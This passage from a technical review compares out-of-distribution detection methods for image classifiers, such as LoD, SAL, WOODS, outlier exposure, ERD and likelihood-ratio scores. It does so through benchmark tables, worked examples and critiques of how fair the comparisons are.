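With CIFAR-10 as inliers, Geng and colleagues report in one table an average FPR95 over five outlier sources of 50.04% for MSP and 0.48% for LoD. The two methods trained on different data, so this roughly hundredfold gap doesn't measure only the difference between losses and confidence. LoD trained on an unlabelled mixture whose outliers came from the same source as the test outliers. For the test on house numbers, one in ten pictures in the mixture was a house number. The MSP classifier trained only on labelled inliers.

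This comparison still shows that a mixture is well worth using if a developer has collected one, but it doesn't show whether the improvement comes from the losses or the data.

MSP had one advantage, which was more labelled training data. Du and colleagues, whose paper has the same baseline figures, explain that methods without a mixture used all 50,000 images with labels, while the mixture methods used 25,000 with labels and the rest without. This probably explains why LoD's accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 73.9%, against 76.0% for the ordinary classifier.

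MSP is also a weak baseline. KNN+ trains a network to give similar images similar features, then measures how far an input is from its nearest training examples. Its FPR95 was 10.3% on the same CIFAR-10 tests without any mixture. On CIFAR-100 it was 46.4%, compared with 79.9% for MSP.

### Outlier exposure

A fairer opponent for LoD is a confidence score whose classifier has also trained on the mixture. Outlier exposure provides one by adding a second term to the classifier's loss:

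L = mean of −log p(y | x) over labelled inliers + λ × mean of −(1/K) Σ_k log p(k | x) over the outlier set

The number λ sets the weight of the second term, which is lowest when the K known classes have equal probabilities. For the three skin diseases, the second term is 2.40 when the probabilities are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, and 1.10 when they are equal. The detector still uses MSP as its score, so any improvement over ordinary MSP comes from the training.

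The method assumes a clean outlier set. If the set is an unlabelled mixture, its inliers also get an even split as their target, while the labelled inliers pull the same predictions towards a single class. In an ideal classifier, an unambiguous inlier ends up with

MSP = [1 + λ(1 − π)/K] / [1 + λ(1 − π)]

With three classes and λ at 0.5, the ideal classifier gives an inlier an MSP of 0.79 when outliers are 10% of the mixture and 0.97 when they are 90%. It gives an outlier that looks nothing like the inliers an MSP of 0.33 in both cases. The inlier still scores higher at a 10% outlier share, but the gap is smaller, so a real network's errors are more likely to reverse the order. At that share, outliers also contribute only a tenth of the second term's weight.

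The results fit this account. On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure's average FPR95 was 18.89% with 10% outliers in the mixture, 14.26% with 50% and 7.10% with 90%. Most of the improvement came from photographs of places, where FPR95 fell from 60% to 20%. However, raising the outlier share also gives the network a larger proportion of outliers to learn from, not just fewer mislabelled inliers.

A variant trains the energy score instead of the confidence. It penalises labelled inliers whose energy is above one limit and supposed outliers whose energy is below another. The inliers in a mixture cause the same conflict, since one penalty pushes inlier energy down and the other pushes it up. With 10% outliers, this variant had an FPR95 of 19.72%, about the same as outlier exposure.

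### How much the mixture itself adds

The table gives average FPR95 over the five standard sources, with 10% outliers in the mixture. The last two columns show how much of the gap between MSP and LoD each method closes.

| Method | Uses the mixture | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Gap closed, CIFAR-10 | Gap closed, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | No | 50.04% | 79.94% | 0% | 0% |
| KNN+ | No | 10.30% | 46.40% | 80% | 43% |
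| Outlier exposure | Yes | 7.38% | 18.89% | 86% | 78% |
| WOODS | Yes | 3.77% | 7.80% | 93% | 92% |
| SAL | Yes | 0.71% | 1.88% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| LoD | Yes | 0.48% | 1.63% | 100% | 100% |

Outlier exposure closes 86% and 78% of the gap while still using MSP as its score, so most of LoD's apparent advantage over confidence comes from the extra data. These percentages are only rough estimates of the data's contribution. KNN+ closes 80% of the gap on CIFAR-10 without extra data, so a better score and a mixture partly substitute for each other.

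The evidence from these sources that losses filter better than gradients is weak. SAL uses the gradients of a classifier that never trained on the mixture, and LoD is only 0.25 percentage points better on CIFAR-100. About three-quarters of that difference comes from textures. SAL's average had a standard deviation of 0.11 points over ten runs, and Geng and colleagues give no such figure for LoD. When outliers made up half the mixture, SAL was slightly better on photographs of places, at 1.27% against LoD's 1.53%.

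There is also little room for improvement, since LoD had an FPR95 of 0.00% on three of the five sources. Each source is a separate dataset, so a detector trained on the mixture could learn differences in cropping, resolution or style as well as in content. CIFAR-100 has its own classes for forests, mountains and bridges, and some photographs of places presumably show the same things. A detector that rejects nearly all of these photographs may partly be recognising which dataset they came from.

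### Unknown classes from the same dataset

Geng and colleagues acknowledge that using separate datasets makes detection easier, and built four harder tests. In the first, six random CIFAR-10 classes are the inliers and the other four are the outliers. Two more take four CIFAR-10 classes as inliers and 10 or 50 non-overlapping CIFAR-100 classes as outliers. The last uses TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, taking 20 classes as inliers and 180 as outliers. They repeated each test with five random choices of classes. The table gives average FPR95 with 10% outliers in the mixture.

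| Method | Other 4 CIFAR-10 classes | 10 CIFAR-100 classes | 50 CIFAR-100 classes | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 30.83% | 11.40% | 22.21% | 82.30% |
| Energy variant | 38.36% | 16.40% | 36.18% | 88.48% |
| WOODS | 32.33% | 22.39% | 22.12% | 74.60% |
| SAL | 12.95% | 4.76% | 10.66% | 48.35% |
| LoD | 2.56% | 1.50% | 1.96% | 47.61% |

These are the strongest results for losses. On the CIFAR-10 split, LoD missed about a fifth as many outliers as SAL and a twelfth as many as outlier exposure, using the same kind of mixture. All three had nearly the same classification accuracy, averaging about 91.5% over the four tests.

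The other methods had no published results on these splits, so Geng and colleagues ran them with the released code. This is a reasonable way to compare methods, but researchers usually know best how to set up their own. Settings that suit SAL or WOODS on 100 classes may not suit them on six. Du and colleagues tested SAL on other near outliers, such as one half of the CIFAR-100 classes against the other half, but there are no LoD results on those tests for comparison.

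On TinyImageNet, LoD's FPR95 was only 0.74 points lower than SAL's, but its AUROC was 0.916, compared with 0.867 for SAL. LoD must therefore have separated outliers from inliers better at thresholds other than the one that accepts 95% of inliers. A clinic willing to send more ordinary cases to a specialist could benefit from that, but at the 95% threshold both methods would miss nearly half the outliers.

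LoD still had an FPR95 of 45% when outliers made up 90% of the TinyImageNet mixture, so a shortage of outliers doesn't seem to explain the poor result. The 95% threshold depends on the hardest inliers, and the network may not have learned features that describe all 20 known classes well enough to separate those inliers from 180 similar classes.

LoD's advantage over confidence and energy shrinks when most of the mixture is outliers. On the CIFAR-10 split with 90% outliers, LoD had an FPR95 of 2.19%, compared with 6.4% for outlier exposure and 2.95% for the energy variant. Treating the whole mixture as outliers then mislabels few examples, so filtering adds little. Losses therefore seem to help most when outliers resemble the inliers and make up a small part of the mixture, provided the network can learn to tell them apart.

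The choice of network made less difference. On the CIFAR-10 split, LoD's FPR95 fell from 2.56% to 2.29% as the network grew from 2.2 million to 21.3 million parameters. Three networks with such similar results can't establish that LoD follows scaling laws, though Geng and colleagues write that it seems to.

### ERD and ordinary ensembles

ERD also gives the mixture a false label, but it repeats this with several known labels and flags inputs on which the resulting networks disagree. Țifrea and colleagues compared it with an ordinary ensemble, a group of networks trained separately on the labelled inliers, without the mixture. The ensemble averages the networks' probabilities and flags inputs for which the average is spread over many classes, so its score is a form of confidence.

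The same comparison includes a binary classifier that separates labelled inliers from the mixture. It uses the same data as ERD but doesn't learn the known classes. Half of each mixture was outliers. The table gives AUROC on near outliers.

| Inliers and outliers | Ordinary ensemble | Binary classifier | ERD |
|---|---|---|---|
| House-number digits, 0–4 and 5–9 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10, five classes and the other five | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
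| CIFAR-100, 50 classes and the other 50 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.81 |

ERD was best in all three tests, but it beat the ordinary ensemble by only 0.03 in two of them. On the CIFAR-10 split, with each detector's threshold set to catch 95% of outliers, ERD kept 57% of inliers and the ordinary ensemble kept 39%. ERD used three networks, compared with five in the ordinary ensemble.

Extra data doesn't guarantee better detection. The binary classifier used the mixture and still did worse than the ordinary ensemble on house numbers and CIFAR-100. It had an AUROC of 1.00 in every test where the outliers came from a different dataset, so the mixture was enough for it to detect easy outliers but not near ones.

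On a benchmark of medical images where the outliers were unseen diseases, ERD reached an average AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.85 for the best competing method. This benchmark is closer than the tests on everyday objects to the hospital use that motivates ERD.

ERD's networks also make it possible to compare scores while keeping the data and training the same. Țifrea and colleagues trained five-network ensembles and scored them once by disagreement and once by the entropy of the average probabilities, as for an ordinary ensemble. Over six tests, the average AUROC was 0.94 for disagreement and 0.77 for entropy. Ordinary ensembles scored by entropy averaged 0.87, so training on the mixture made the confidence score worse on average, even though the networks had learned something useful about the outliers.

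Averaging the networks' probabilities hides how much they disagree. Suppose one network gives a new rash probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 for eczema, psoriasis and acne, and another gives it 0.05, 0.91 and 0.04. The averages are 0.475, 0.485 and 0.04, with an entropy of 0.83. If both networks give an ambiguous known case 0.50, 0.46 and 0.04, its entropy is also 0.83. Entropy therefore can't separate the two photographs, but the disagreement is 0.85 for the rash and 0 for the known case. With CIFAR-100 as inliers and house numbers as outliers, entropy had an AUROC of 0.36 and disagreement had 1.00. On the CIFAR-10 split, though, both had 0.91.

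These results don't test a loss directly, since disagreement is measured by comparing predictions, but they do show that a confidence score can fail to reflect what a network has learned from a mixture.

ERD and LoD have similar aims but very different published results on CIFAR-10. When outliers made up half the mixture, LoD had an AUROC of 0.995 with the classes split six and four, and ERD had 0.89 with them split five and five. The studies used different networks and mixtures, and LoD trains a second detector, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from the false label.

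### Clean outliers on plant photographs

*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* tests these methods independently of the groups that developed them. Its classifier labels photographs of apple leaves as healthy or as having one of four diseases. It uses 1,600 general photographs as training outliers, and for WOODS it mixes these with 1,505 unlabelled leaf images. The test outliers come from other sources, so the AUROC figures aren't comparable with those from the standard tests.

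| Method | Training outliers | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | None | 0.482 | 0.775 | 0.415 |
| Separate yes-or-no outputs | None | 0.751 | 0.844 | 0.794 |
| WOODS | In a mixture | 0.777 | 0.874 | 0.762 |
| Outlier exposure | Clean | 0.873 | 0.933 | 0.826 |
| Energy variant | Clean | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.952 |
| Extra class | Clean | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

WOODS did better than MSP but worse than the methods with clean outliers. It was also hard to train. With the first settings, the penalty for rejecting inliers grew until validation accuracy fell by 20%, and training became stable only after a cap on the penalty and two other changes. The second row is arguably more damaging for WOODS, because replacing the softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each class did about as well without any outliers. The experiments included only small searches for good settings,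 so WOODS might do better with more tuning.

The last row matters most for comparing losses and confidence. Its method uses an extra class for the outliers, as LoD's filter does, but with every label correct. The paper treats this result as an upper bound because the method has labelled outliers from the start. But outlier exposure and the energy variant trained on the same 1,600 outlier photographs, so access to outliers doesn't explain why the extra class did so much better.

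Other differences might explain the extra-class network's advantage. It started from ImageNet weights, while the other two methods fine-tuned an already trained leaf classifier at a low learning rate. The extra-class network also had separate yes-or-no outputs, which helped even without outliers. The result favours an extra class over confidence, but it comes from one small dataset. Bitterwolf and colleagues found the reverse when CIFAR-100 images were the unfamiliar outliers.

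The MSP figure for flowers is doubtful. The AUROC is 0.415 in the paper's table but 0.58 in the text, for what appears to be the same test. Reversing the order of the scores turns one figure into the other, so one of them may have been computed with the wrong sign. Even 0.58 is poor, and the network's internal features contained better information. The distance to the five nearest training images, measured with those features, had an AUROC of 0.81.

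### What a clean test would change

A clean test would use the same mixture and second detector for every filter and change only the score that selects the candidate outliers. It would compare the loss against the extra class, MSP and energy.

The scores should also come from the same network, or the test would change the training as well as the score. All three can come from LoD's own filter, with MSP as the largest probability among the known classes and energy computed from the known classes' logits. The loss and the energy E then have a simple relation:

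loss = log[1 + exp(−E − f_(K+1))]

Here f_(K+1) is the logit of the extra class. Suppose two photographs both have logits of 4, 1 and 0 for the known diseases, and so the same energy of −4.07. If the extra class has a logit of 1 for the first and 5 for the second, their losses are 3.11 and 0.33. The loss depends on the extra class's logit, which this energy score leaves out. MSP depends on it too, but also falls when the network assigns similar probabilities to two known diseases. If that is the main difference, the loss should beat MSP by more on CIFAR-100, where the classifier's predictions are often uncertain, than on CIFAR-10.

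A second comparison would compute MSP with both an ordinary classifier and the network trained on the mixture. This would measure the effect of the training with the score held fixed. Both comparisons need the same rule for choosing candidates, because K-means and a fixed threshold could select very different numbers of examples. If the loss is averaged over all epochs, the other scores should be too. The test should also count each filter's errors, which may not show in the second detector's results.

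Existing comparisons cover parts of this test. LoD and SAL have similar second detectors and use the same kind of mixture, but their filters use different scores and are trained differently. Another comparison replaced SAL's filter with GradNorm and changed nothing else, but neither filter used a loss, MSP or energy as its score.

Abbas and colleagues come closer by replacing Medix's filter with an MSP filter and keeping the second detector. The MSP filter did much worse, as it did on CIFAR-100. With CIFAR-10 as inliers, its FPR95 was 24.2% on house numbers and 52.6% on textures, compared with 0.06% and 0.96% for Medix's own filter. They chose Medix's settings to maximise detection performance, which may have widened the difference. They cite LoD but give no results for it.

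The MSP filter also did worse than no filter. Outlier exposure, which treated the whole mixture as outliers, had an FPR95 of 1.1% on house numbers and 7.8% on textures. Abbas and colleagues blame the inliers that the MSP filter lets into the candidate set, but the high-confidence outliers it leaves out probably matter more. Inliers can't be the whole explanation, because they made up half of the set that outlier exposure used and should make up a smaller share of the low-confidence candidates, since outliers tend to have lower confidence than inliers. The two methods' different training losses may also account for some of the difference.

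A full test would be most useful on unknown classes from the same dataset, with outliers at about 10% of the mixture. In that setting, FPR95 on CIFAR-10 ranged from 2.56% for LoD to 38.36% for the energy variant, so differences between filters could show up. On house numbers, FPR95 is so close to zero for both SAL and LoD that even a much better filter could hardly lower it.

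## What if the mixture has few outliers or the wrong ones?

In most comparisons of LoD, SAL and WOODS, outliers made up 10% of the mixture and came from the same source as the test outliers. A clinic can't control how many outliers its mixture contains or what kind it will see next. There may be hardly any in a quiet month, and later ones may differ from those in the mixture. A new camera may also make eczema look unlike any of the labelled examples.

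### Results by outlier share

Geng and colleagues tested outlier shares of 10%, 50% and 90%, and Du and colleagues also tried 5%. The table gives FPR95. The CIFAR-100 figures are averaged over the five standard outlier sources, and the CIFAR-10 figures are for six known classes against the other four.

| Inliers | Method | 5% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | WOODS | 9.33% | 7.80% | 6.74% | 3.64% |
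| CIFAR-100 | SAL | 2.79% | 1.88% | 1.40% | 1.75% |
| CIFAR-100 | LoD | Not tested | 1.63% | 1.05% | 0.65% |
| Six CIFAR-10 classes | WOODS | Not tested | 32.33% | 17.89% | 12.82% |
| Six CIFAR-10 classes | SAL | Not tested | 12.95% | 12.76% | 12.95% |
| Six CIFAR-10 classes | LoD | Not tested | 2.56% | 2.32% | 2.19% |

LoD improved slightly as outliers became more common, as expected from its ideal classifier, unlike the autoencoders in the earlier simulations. WOODS improved most. On CIFAR-100, SAL did best when outliers made up 50% of the mixture. Most of its variation came from photographs of places, where FPR95 was 6.2% with 5% outliers, 1.3% with 50% and 2.8% with 90%.

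Du and colleagues also measured SAL's filtering errors over a wider range of shares, with CIFAR-100 as inliers and textures as outliers.

| Outlier share | Outliers misfiled | Inliers misfiled | FPR95 after the second detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 37% | 3.1% | 5.77% |
| 10% | 30% | 3.7% | 5.73% |
| 20% | 22% | 4.5% | 5.71% |
| 50% | 20% | 4.7% | 5.64% |
| 70% | 23% | 4.7% | 5.79% |
| 90% | 26% | 4.8% | 5.88% |
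| 100% | 29% | 4.8% | 5.92% |

The filter missed the largest share of outliers, 37%, when they were rarest, probably because so few outliers had little influence on the direction SAL uses to score examples. Its error rose again when outliers made up more than 50% of the mixture, which agrees with the team's theoretical bound. The last figure for inliers is odd, because a mixture of pure outliers has no inliers to misclassify.

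The final FPR95 hardly changed, even though the candidate set did. At a 5% share, 1,000 mixture images would give about 32 textures and 29 inliers as candidates, so nearly half the second detector's "outliers" would be inliers. At 50%, the candidates would be 400 textures and 24 inliers. A very impure candidate set evidently does little harm to the second detector when the outliers look as different from the inliers as textures do. The near-outlier tests don't go below a 10% share, so they don't show whether the same impurity would do little harm with near outliers.

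### A mixture without outliers

Geng and colleagues define the outlier share as greater than zero, so their experiments don't include a mixture with no outliers. Du and colleagues call that case "straightforward", and Abbas and colleagues call it trivial. It would be trivial for a developer who already knew there were no outliers, but developers use a detector partly to find that out.

LoD's filter can't return an empty set, because two-cluster K-means always returns two groups. With no outliers, LoD's ideal classifier gives every mixture example a probability of 0.5 for the extra class and a loss of 0.69. A real network's losses would vary around a similar value, and if they formed a bell curve, K-means would split them near the middle. About 12,500 of 25,000 inliers would then become candidate outliers.

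The harm would depend on what distinguishes the low-loss half. If the difference were due to chance, the second detector could learn it only by memorising individual images. But if the low-loss photographs were recognisably different, for example darker, then dark photographs would be twice as common among the candidates as among the labelled inliers, and the detector would learn to reject them. Resetting its threshold to accept 95% of labelled inliers would limit the false alarms, but the ranking would still reflect brightness instead of disease.

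Very rare outliers could cause the same failure. If outliers make up 1% of the mixture, the ideal inlier loss is 0.70 and the ideal outlier loss is 0. K-means would isolate the outliers only if the inliers' losses had a standard deviation below about 0.08. With a wider spread, it would split the inliers instead.

A developer could check for this using the lower group's mean loss. It should be close to zero if the group consists of clear outliers, and well above zero if the group is the lower half of the inliers. Near outliers would make the check less reliable, because their losses can also be well above zero.

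SAL would do less damage. Its usual threshold would flag about 5% of a pure inlier mixture, or 1,250 of 25,000 images. The flagged share is also a weak sign of whether the mixture contains outliers. By the error rates above, SAL would flag 6.1% of a mixture in which 5% of the images were textures.

Medix's published algorithm has a stopping rule, so it can finish without marking any candidates, which would be the correct result here. But that depends on a well-chosen stopping threshold, and Abbas and colleagues don't test this case.

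### Outliers that were not in the mixture

Du and colleagues tested what happens when the mixture's outliers come from a different source than the test outliers. They took the mixture's outliers from a collection of 300,000 random images and its inliers from CIFAR-10, then tested the detectors on the five standard sources. Geng and colleagues repeated the test with 25,000 of the random images. Both teams report an outlier share of 10%. The table compares the average FPR95 with the earlier results, where the mixture contained outliers from the test source.

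| Method | Same source as the test | 300,000 random images | 25,000 random images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 7.38% | 17.92% | 56.53% |
| Energy variant | 8.52% | 13.28% | 40.23% |
| WOODS | 3.77% | 9.64% | 9.76% |
| SAL | 0.71% | 7.50% | 8.08% |
| LoD | 0.48% | Not tested | 5.67% |

LoD still performed best, but it missed about 12 times as many outliers as when the mixture matched the test. Its advantage over SAL came mainly from photographs of places (11.8% against 18.0%) and textures (4.7% against 8.4%). On one of the five sources, the two methods differed by 0.06 percentage points.

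A mismatched mixture can lose most of its value. KNN+, which uses no mixture, had an average FPR95 of 10.30% on the same five sources, barely worse than WOODS with random images. LoD's 5.67% is a real improvement on KNN+, but a developer would have to decide whether that improvement justifies collecting the mixture and training on it.

The last column probably understates how well outlier exposure works. Something seems to have gone wrong in the training, because accuracy on the known classes was 83.0% in that run, compared with 94.2% in Du and colleagues' test. Its FPR95 of 56.53% was also worse than the 50.04% an ordinary classifier gets with MSP.

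The mixture had only 25,000 inliers, so 300,000 outliers would have made up 92% of it. The stated outlier share of 10% is therefore presumably how often training draws an outlier, not how many different outliers there are. If so, the results at low shares may be too optimistic for a clinic that has collected only a few dozen outliers.

Another experiment used two versions of TinyImageNet as outliers, with CIFAR-100 as inliers. One version crops a small patch from each picture, and the other shrinks the whole picture. The mixture contained outliers from one version, and the test outliers came from the other.

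| Version in the mixture | Version at test | FPR95, SAL | FPR95, LoD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropped | Shrunk | 43.11% | 23.54% |
| Shrunk | Cropped | 19.30% | 9.67% |

LoD roughly halved SAL's error in both directions. It still missed almost a quarter of the shrunk pictures, even though the two versions come from the same dataset and differ more in image processing than in the kind of outlier. The shrunk pictures may be harder to detect because they usually show whole objects at a small size, as CIFAR-100 does, while a crop often shows only a fragment.

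Țifrea and colleagues tested a milder change with ERD. The mixture contained clean images of five unknown CIFAR-10 classes, and the test images of those classes had corruptions such as blur or noise. AUROC averaged 0.93 for mild corruption and 0.91 for severe corruption, with a low of 0.86 for the worst kind of severe corruption. An ordinary ensemble averaged 0.82 for mild corruption and 0.85 for severe. The inliers stayed clean, so the corruption itself may have made the outliers easier to detect.

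### Known classes under new conditions

A new camera causes a different problem, because the mixture then contains eczema photographs that look unlike the labelled ones. If the labelled data has nothing like the new photographs, LoD's ideal classifier gives them a loss of zero, the same as for a carpet, so LoD would treat them as outliers. In a real network, the features that the old and new eczema photographs share should raise the loss, but Geng and colleagues don't test by how much.

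Results for ERD suggest the concern is justified. Țifrea and colleagues put mildly corrupted CIFAR-10 images in the mixture and counted them as outliers, even though they showed the known classes. ERD separated them from clean images with an average AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.68 for an ordinary ensemble. On CIFAR-10v2, a second set of images collected to match CIFAR-10, ERD reached an AUROC of 0.76, and a version trained from scratch reached 0.91. The team used these tests as a hard benchmark and acknowledges that a developer may not want to flag such images. For a clinic with a new camera, this better separation would mean more false alarms.

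Bai, Canal and colleagues (2023), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, add the shifted inliers to the description of the mixture:

P_wild = (1 − π_c − π_s) P_in + π_c P_shifted + π_s P_new

Here π_c is the share of the mixture that comes from known classes under new conditions (shifted inliers), and π_s is the share from new classes. WOODS handles this mixture badly. To reject as much of it as possible, WOODS places its boundary just outside the labelled inliers, so the shifted inliers fall on the wrong side. Training then pushes all their logits down, which also makes the classifier worse at predicting their classes.

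Their method, SCONE, changes one constraint in WOODS. WOODS requires most labelled inliers to have an energy below 0, while SCONE requires an energy below a negative number η. Suppose η is −5 and switching to the new camera raises an eczema photograph's energy by at most 3. If the ordinary photograph meets SCONE's constraint, the new one has an energy below −2, and the detector accepts it. Under WOODS, the ordinary photograph might have an energy of −0.5, so the new one could reach 2.5 and be rejected.

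SCONE therefore separates new conditions from new classes only by their distance from the labelled inliers. It should work if the new camera changes the network's features less than a new disease does. An outlier as close to the inliers as the shifted photographs are would get the same low energy.

Bai and colleagues' theory supports better classification of shifted inliers, but not better detection of new classes. They analyse two classes whose logits are always equal and opposite. An energy below −5 then puts the logits at least 10 apart, so a shift that changes the difference by less than 10 can't change the predicted class. But in this model the energy never rises above −0.69, so a detector that rejects positive energies would accept every input.

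In the experiments, SCONE did classify corrupted images much more accurately than WOODS. In one experiment, handwritten digits were the inliers, and the mixture was 30% corrupted digits and 40% pictures of clothing. Accuracy on corrupted digits was 88.1% for WOODS and 96.5% for SCONE, with almost no difference on clean digits. FPR95 on the clothing was below 0.2% for both. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, accuracy was 52.8% for WOODS and 84.7% for SCONE.

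*Bridging OOD Detection and Generalization* (Wang and Li, 2024) relies on similarity more directly. It builds a graph whose points are randomly altered copies of the images. Two points have a strong link if they are likely to come from the same original, and points from labelled images of the same class get an additional link. The network learns features that bring linked points together and push others apart.

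In their example, sketches of angels and tigers are the inliers, paintings of angels and tigers are the shifted inliers, and pandas are the new class. A painted angel should end up near the sketched angels if sharing a class links images strongly enough compared with sharing a style. If style matters more, the painted angels and tigers may end up together instead. Over five sets of outliers, the method's FPR95 averaged 8.34 percentage points lower than SCONE's.

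Neither team's main metrics directly measure what the clinic wants to know. Accuracy on shifted inliers measures how often the classifier picks the right class, whether or not the detector accepts the image. FPR95 measures only how often the detector accepts images from new classes. A system could score well on both and still send every photograph from the new camera to a specialist.

### Small mixtures and the cost of retraining

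If outliers change often, a developer needs a method that works with a small, recent mixture. Țifrea and colleagues reduced ERD's unlabelled set to 500 inliers and 500 outliers. The table gives AUROC for five-network ensembles, measured on the unlabelled images themselves. The larger sets had 5,000 images.

| Inliers and outliers | ERD, 5,000 images | ERD, 1,000 images | Ordinary ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
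| House-number digits, 0–4 and 5–9 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10, five classes and the other five | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-100, 50 classes and the other 50 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

With 1,000 images, ERD still outperformed the ordinary ensemble, though by only 0.01 on CIFAR-100. Half the images were outliers, a far larger share than most clinics would see. The team warns that the unlabelled set needs at least some examples of the new classes, so ERD doesn't suit problems where outliers are extremely rare.

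ERD also takes little compute to update. Its networks start from an existing classifier and stop within ten epochs, or about six minutes when trained in parallel on separate GPUs. Two networks did almost as well as three. LoD trains its filter for 100 epochs and its second detector for another 100, and must repeat both for a new mixture. SAL can keep its original classifier and repeat only the gradient calculations and the second detector's training.

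Even an update that takes little compute leaves a delay. Țifrea and colleagues propose running ERD at the end of each week and say that it isn't suitable for real-time detection. A disease that first appears on Monday is therefore missing from the mixture used to train that week's detector.

Frequent retraining also gives anyone who can submit inputs some influence over the detector. They could change the share of outliers, or send unusual pictures of a known class so that the filter treats them as outliers. The mixtures in the LoD and SAL experiments came from standard datasets, so their error rates don't reflect the effects of deliberate tampering.

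In the hospital that Țifrea and colleagues imagine, experts label the flagged X-rays and add them to the training data. The new disease then becomes a known class, and the hospital has to retrain the diagnostic classifier as well as the detector.

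## Does loss work on inputs the model never trained on?

To flag a new disease on the day it first appears, a detector needs a score that works without any outliers in its training data. MSP is one such score. Another comes from a generative model trained only on inliers, which gives a probability density p(x) to the whole input rather than a probability to each class. Its loss on a new input is the negative log-likelihood:

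loss = −log p(x)

The detector flags inputs with a high loss and needs no labels. For images, researchers usually take the logarithm to base 2 and divide by the number of pixel values, which gives a loss in bits per dimension.

### Outliers with a lower loss than inliers

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this score with Glow, a normalizing flow. A flow transforms each image through reversible steps into a point from a simple distribution, so it can calculate each image's likelihood exactly. The table gives average losses in bits per dimension on images that were not in the training set.

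| Training data | Loss on inliers | Outliers | Loss on outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.833 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | SVHN (house numbers) | 2.389 |

Both rankings are backwards, because the out-of-distribution images get the higher likelihood. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the second difference adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. The model therefore assigns a typical house-number image about 2^3,300 times the likelihood of a typical CIFAR-10 image.

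A model trained on CelebA's faces also gave house numbers a higher likelihood than faces, and one trained on ImageNet gave CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers a higher likelihood than ImageNet images. Two other kinds of generative model showed the same reversal when trained on clothing or CIFAR-10. A model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 a higher likelihood, so the reversal isn't symmetric. Overfitting doesn't explain it, because even on CIFAR-10's training images the loss was 3.386, far above the loss on house numbers.

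Flagging low losses instead of high ones would not solve the problem. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and measured an AUROC of 0.083 on house numbers, 0.609 on traffic signs and 1.000 on random noise (*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, 2019). Flagging low losses would raise the AUROC on house numbers to 0.917 but lower it on random noise to 0.

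### Low variance, simple images and typical sets

Nalisnick and colleagues trace the reversal to low-level statistics. Images of house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 images, but their pixel values vary less. For a simplified version of Glow, they derive an approximation in which this lower variance gives house numbers the higher likelihood whatever the model's weights. To check this, they moved the pixel values of images towards grey, and the likelihood rose.

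Even a perfect model can have this problem. Suppose each of an inlier's 3,072 values independently follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model has learned this distribution exactly. Each value adds half its square to the loss, plus a constant. If the outliers' values also have mean 0 but a variance of 0.8, their average loss is lower by 0.1 per value, or about 307 in total. The inliers' total loss has a standard deviation of only 39, so almost every outlier gets a lower loss than almost every inlier.

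The most likely input in this example is all zeros, but no inlier looks like that. Because each input has so many values, the squares of an inlier's values nearly always add up to about 3,072. In information theory, inputs with close to the usual loss form the typical set, and an input can fall outside it because its loss is too low. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) therefore proposes flagging a batch of inputs if its mean loss is unusually far from the expected value in either direction. This test can't detect outliers that have the usual loss. For a Glow model trained on faces, the mean loss of CIFAR images was closer to the expected value than the mean loss of new faces was.

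Serrà and colleagues instead explain the likelihoods by image complexity. A plain image is easy to predict from pixel to pixel, whatever it shows. They estimated complexity by the size of each image after standard image compression, and for models trained on CIFAR-10 the correlation between compressed size and likelihood was below −0.9. They also averaged random noise over larger and larger blocks of pixels, and the likelihood rose as the images became simpler. Averaging noise also lowers its variance, so this experiment doesn't distinguish their explanation from that of Nalisnick and colleagues.

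### Subtracting a background loss

In theory, the best score for an input x is p_out(x)/p_in(x), its density among outliers divided by its density among inliers. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) shows that likelihood alone is optimal if outliers are uniformly distributed. Uniformly distributed images look like random noise, which Glow detected with an AUROC of 1.000. Most real outliers are ordinary pictures, so a second model trained on pictures in general should approximate p_out better than a uniform distribution does.

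Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, train this background model on altered inliers. They replace some values at random, typically 10% to 20% of them, which damages the shapes but preserves general features such as the amount of black background. In terms of losses, their score is

score = main loss − background loss

Suppose the background model has average losses of 3.5 on clothing and 1.9 on digits. Combined with the main losses from Nalisnick and colleagues, this gives:

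| Images | Main loss | Background loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing (inliers) | 2.96 | 3.5 | −0.54 |
| Digits (outliers) | 1.83 | 1.9 | −0.07 |

The main model's loss ranks clothing as more outlying than digits, and the subtraction reverses this ranking. Both models have low loss on digits because digits are mostly black, while what the main model learned about clothing lowers its loss only on clothing.

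In Ren and colleagues' experiments, AUROC on digits rose from 0.089 to 0.994, compared with 0.734 for a classifier's MSP. On house numbers, with CIFAR-10 as inliers, it rose from 0.095 to 0.930. The improvement was smaller on bacterial DNA, where the inliers were 10 classes discovered before 2011 and the outliers were 60 discovered after 2016. AUROC rose from 0.626 to 0.755, compared with 0.634 for MSP. The team chose the background model's settings using other outliers, such as bacteria discovered between those dates.

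Serrà and colleagues use the compressed size of the image as the background loss, so they don't need to train a second model. The table gives AUROC for Glow trained on CIFAR-10.

| Outliers | Loss | Loss minus compressed size |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.001 | 1.000 |
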